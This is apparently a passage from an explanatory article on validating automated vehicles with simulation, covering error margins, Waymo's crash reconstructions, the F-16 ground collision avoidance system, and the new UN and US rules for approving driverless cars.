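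Traffic models are the hardest to check. A dummy on a track follows a script, so it can't show whether simulated drivers respond as real ones do. To check that, the tester has to make the test car follow its recorded path in simulation and compare the simulated road users with the recorded ones. Because a real driver could have either braked or changed lanes in the same situation, the tester has to compare many similar events to see whether simulated drivers brake about as often, as hard and as late as real ones.

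Few studies go through all these steps. Lambertenghi and colleagues' mapping study examined 235 publications that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61, about a quarter, reported measurements from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Even those may not show which error changed a verdict.

### Turning a measured error into a safety margin

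Suppose the tester repeats one of the car-following runs on a track. The car starts 12 m behind the leader, closing at 4 m/s, and the safe controller brakes from the start. With exact motion, the simulated gap never falls below 10 m, while the smallest gap on the track is 9.2 m. Both runs pass easily, but adding the 0.8 m difference to every required gap may not be the right correction.

The recordings show why that would be a mistake. In this invented case, the brakes took 0.15 s to respond and then delivered 3.6 m/s² instead of 4. The radar also overstated the gap by up to 0.3 m. If w is the closing speed in m/s, the gap at which the safe controller must take over is no longer 5 + w²/8 but

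5 + 0.3 + 0.15w + w²/7.2

| Closing speed (m/s) | Gap needed in the original simulation (m) | Original plus a flat 1.1 m (m) | Gap needed with the measured errors (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 13.0 | 14.1 | 15.4 |
| 12 | 23.0 | 24.1 | 27.1 |

The flat allowance of 0.8 m for the brakes and 0.3 m for the radar is right at the speed of the track test but 3 m too small at 12 m/s. The size of an error in one run doesn't apply to other runs, so the tester should find the cause of the error and model it.

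The radar error widens the unsafe set. The decision module should treat every measured gap of 5.3 m or less as unsafe, since the true gap may be 5 m. The brake errors shrink the recoverable set but don't change the unsafe set.

The allowance also depends on the number of error measurements. If a car makes 19 test stops under the same conditions, the chance that the next stop will be worse than all of them is 1 in 20. Lowering that chance to 1 in 1,000 takes 999 stops. These figures apply only to the conditions tested, so stops on dry asphalt can't be used to set the allowance for a wet bridge.

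### Recorded road events

Many dangerous situations can't be staged, but cars have already recorded some of them. Before simulating a recorded event with a newer software version, the tester should simulate it with the version that was driving at the time. If the simulated car doesn't do roughly what the real car did, the simulator is inaccurate, and its results for the newer version mean little.

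Waymo used its road recordings in this way for its 2020 account of its public-road safety record, which covered 6.1 million miles, most of them driven with a human behind the wheel who could take over. Whenever the human did, Waymo simulated what would have happened if they hadn't. Of the 47 collisions or other contacts in the account, 29 happened only in simulation. The same calculation identifies needless takeovers in runtime assurance, except that here the safe controller is a person. The result depends heavily on the traffic model, because nobody knows what the other driver would have done.

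The company also reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, which is unsurprising because sober driving within the speed limit would have prevented many of them. It avoided 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver.

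A figure like 82% is hard to judge without knowing how a good human driver would have done. Waymo's researchers built a reference model called NIEON, which represents a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. In a smaller set of the reconstructed crashes, NIEON avoided 62.5% and Waymo's software avoided 75%. NIEON is a demanding standard because no human is always attentive. But both figures come from simulation, and nobody can repeat a fatal crash on the road to check them. Waymo can still check how its car brakes and how quickly real drivers react.

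In 2026, Waymo introduced its World Model, a neural network that generates camera and lidar data for situations its cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado. This could expose failures that no recording contains, but it also means there is no recording to check the result against. The model needs to match recordings of ordinary drives, but that doesn't show that it simulates a tornado accurately.

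European Commission researchers tested how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a register of vehicle regulations. They used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a naturalistic driving study. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. Testers more often need to tell crashes from near-crashes, which is harder, and both measures would probably score lower on that task.

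### A takeover system in service

The best-known runtime assurance system in service is the automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began installing on its F-16 fighters in 2014. The untrusted controller in this system is the pilot, who may be disoriented, fixated on a target or unconscious.

The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if an automatic recovery began now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the recovery is about to become impossible, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. Simulating the recovery avoids the late takeovers that occur when a system projects only the pilot's present course.

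An aircraft in a 30° dive at 250 m/s loses about 210 m of altitude while pulling out at 5 g. Each second of delay before the pull adds another 125 m. A one-second error in predicting the roll therefore matters more than a 10% error in the strength of the pull, which changes the loss by about 30 m.

The designers' first aim was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to avoid collisions. Pilots would soon have switched off a system that interrupted low-level flying. Engineers tested the system in simulation and then in flight against real terrain before it entered service. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots in all.

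These saves are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, which no simulation could provide. Calculating its failure rate would also require the number of dives in which it should have acted but didn't. Its task is also easier to model than driving, because the ground doesn't move, the map is made in advance, and the system doesn't need a camera to recognise mountains.

### What approval requires

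Regulators now have to decide how much of this evidence is enough. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, voted for two parallel texts on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement, whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

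Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, though UN News expected the regulation to take effect in about a month. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it takes effect in late January 2027. Even then, national authorities still have to issue approvals before driverless cars can go on the road, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out. The rules cover systems that let the driver stop watching the road in at least some conditions, and anything more automated. Ordinary driver assistance falls under other regulations, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

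Both texts require the manufacturer to submit a safety case, made up of claims, arguments and evidence, rather than relying mainly on fixed tests with a pass mark. For the car-following example, one claim might be that the car never comes within 5 m of a leader at constant speed. The argument would be the proof about the recoverable set, and the evidence would be brake measurements, simulated runs and repeats of those runs on a track that support the proof's assumptions. The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system and must keep reporting on the vehicles after they are sold.

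The manufacturer has to show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are all credible. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), an earlier rule on driver assistance, already contains a framework for simulation. It covers what the simulation can do, how closely it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the intended purpose. A late amendment to the new global regulation also requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026). For example, a manufacturer would have to disclose that a toolchain had been validated only on dry roads.

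Assessors can then run their own confirmatory tests, choosing situations based on the vehicle's operating conditions and the claims in its safety case. The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) allows these tests to be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's capabilities. Tests run in the manufacturer's own simulator are subject to its errors, so track tests are more informative where the simulator's accuracy is in doubt.

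Much of the detail is still undecided. In March 2027, WP.29 may adopt the document that explains how to interpret the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). In October 2026, Britain listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision. It also proposed considering rules for what a vehicle does when expected remote support doesn't arrive, the situation that stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

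Carmakers supported the text's adoption but object to parts of it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers in the United States, told the regulator NHTSA that the credibility rules are too prescriptive, covering even the qualifications of individual staff, and that they set no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The second objection is more serious, because without a benchmark one assessor could accept a simulator that is off by 1 m in a braking test while another rejects it, and a manufacturer couldn't know in advance how much testing would be enough. The alliance also considers the requirement that a system never cause a collision unachievable.

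*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five frameworks for assessing credibility, including the European Commission's, and finds that all of them were designed for single models, whereas a driving simulator combines many. A radar model accurate to 0.3 m and a brake model accurate to 10% may each be acceptable, but these figures are not enough to work out how often the two errors together turn a pass into a failure.

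In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported on ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a new document that may help. (PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) It sets out how to qualify a virtual test environment at three levels: how well the simulation performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. Use matters because even an accurate simulator can give worthless results outside its validated range. A manufacturer can submit the qualification as evidence under Regulation 185, but it covers only the simulator, not the car, and doesn't replace the regulation's own requirements.

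### The American approach

The United States is further from having binding rules of this kind. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries that have signed up to the global regulations are expected to start bringing an adopted text into national law or explain in writing why they can't. American law requires safety standards to be objective and measurable, and a comparison with a "competent and careful" driver does not yet meet that requirement.

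NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that runs for a year and may be extended. The proposed chapters include safety cases, behaviour after a crash, remote assistance, and validation with advanced testing methods. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment*, the agency has also studied how 81 existing safety standards apply to new vehicle designs. Neither project sets a minimum level of driving performance that a vehicle must reach in a test.

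### Proof of safety or preparation for the road

The argument for counting simulation as proof starts with the limits of road testing. It would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show that a vehicle causes no more deaths than human drivers do, and a software update can require new evidence. Road tests also expose other people to the failures they are meant to find. Without evidence from simulation, developers would have to either stop updating their software or release updates with little evidence about rare dangers.

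People who would treat simulation only as preparation can support their view with a calculation. A car's failure rate on the road is at most its failure rate in simulation plus the share of simulated passes that would be failures on the road. After 30,000 simulated runs without a failure, the simulated failure rate is below 0.01% at 95% confidence. But if the tester has repeated only 15 of those passes on a track, all without a failure, the share of false passes could still be as high as 18%. Getting that share down to 0.01% would take about 30,000 track runs, so simulation would not have reduced the amount of track testing.

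That calculation is correct, but it uses only whether each run passed, not by how much. If many measurements show that the simulated gap is never wrong by more than 1 m, a run that passes with 4 m to spare will very probably pass on the road too, and confirming this does not take thousands of repeats. This reasoning works when errors are limited in size and grow in a known way, as is usually true of brake and steering errors within the measured range of speeds and surfaces.

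Errors in perception often don't behave like that. A car may miss a pedestrian entirely, and a comfortable margin in simulation offers no protection against that. In the robot car experiment, simulated sensor data hid real failures and produced false ones, while mixed reality, which kept the real sensor data, had the same number of failures as reality in every row. A safety case can therefore reasonably rely on simulation for claims about whether the backup controller can stop the car in time, but claims about whether the car will detect that it needs to stop should rest mainly on real sensor data, including recordings from the road.
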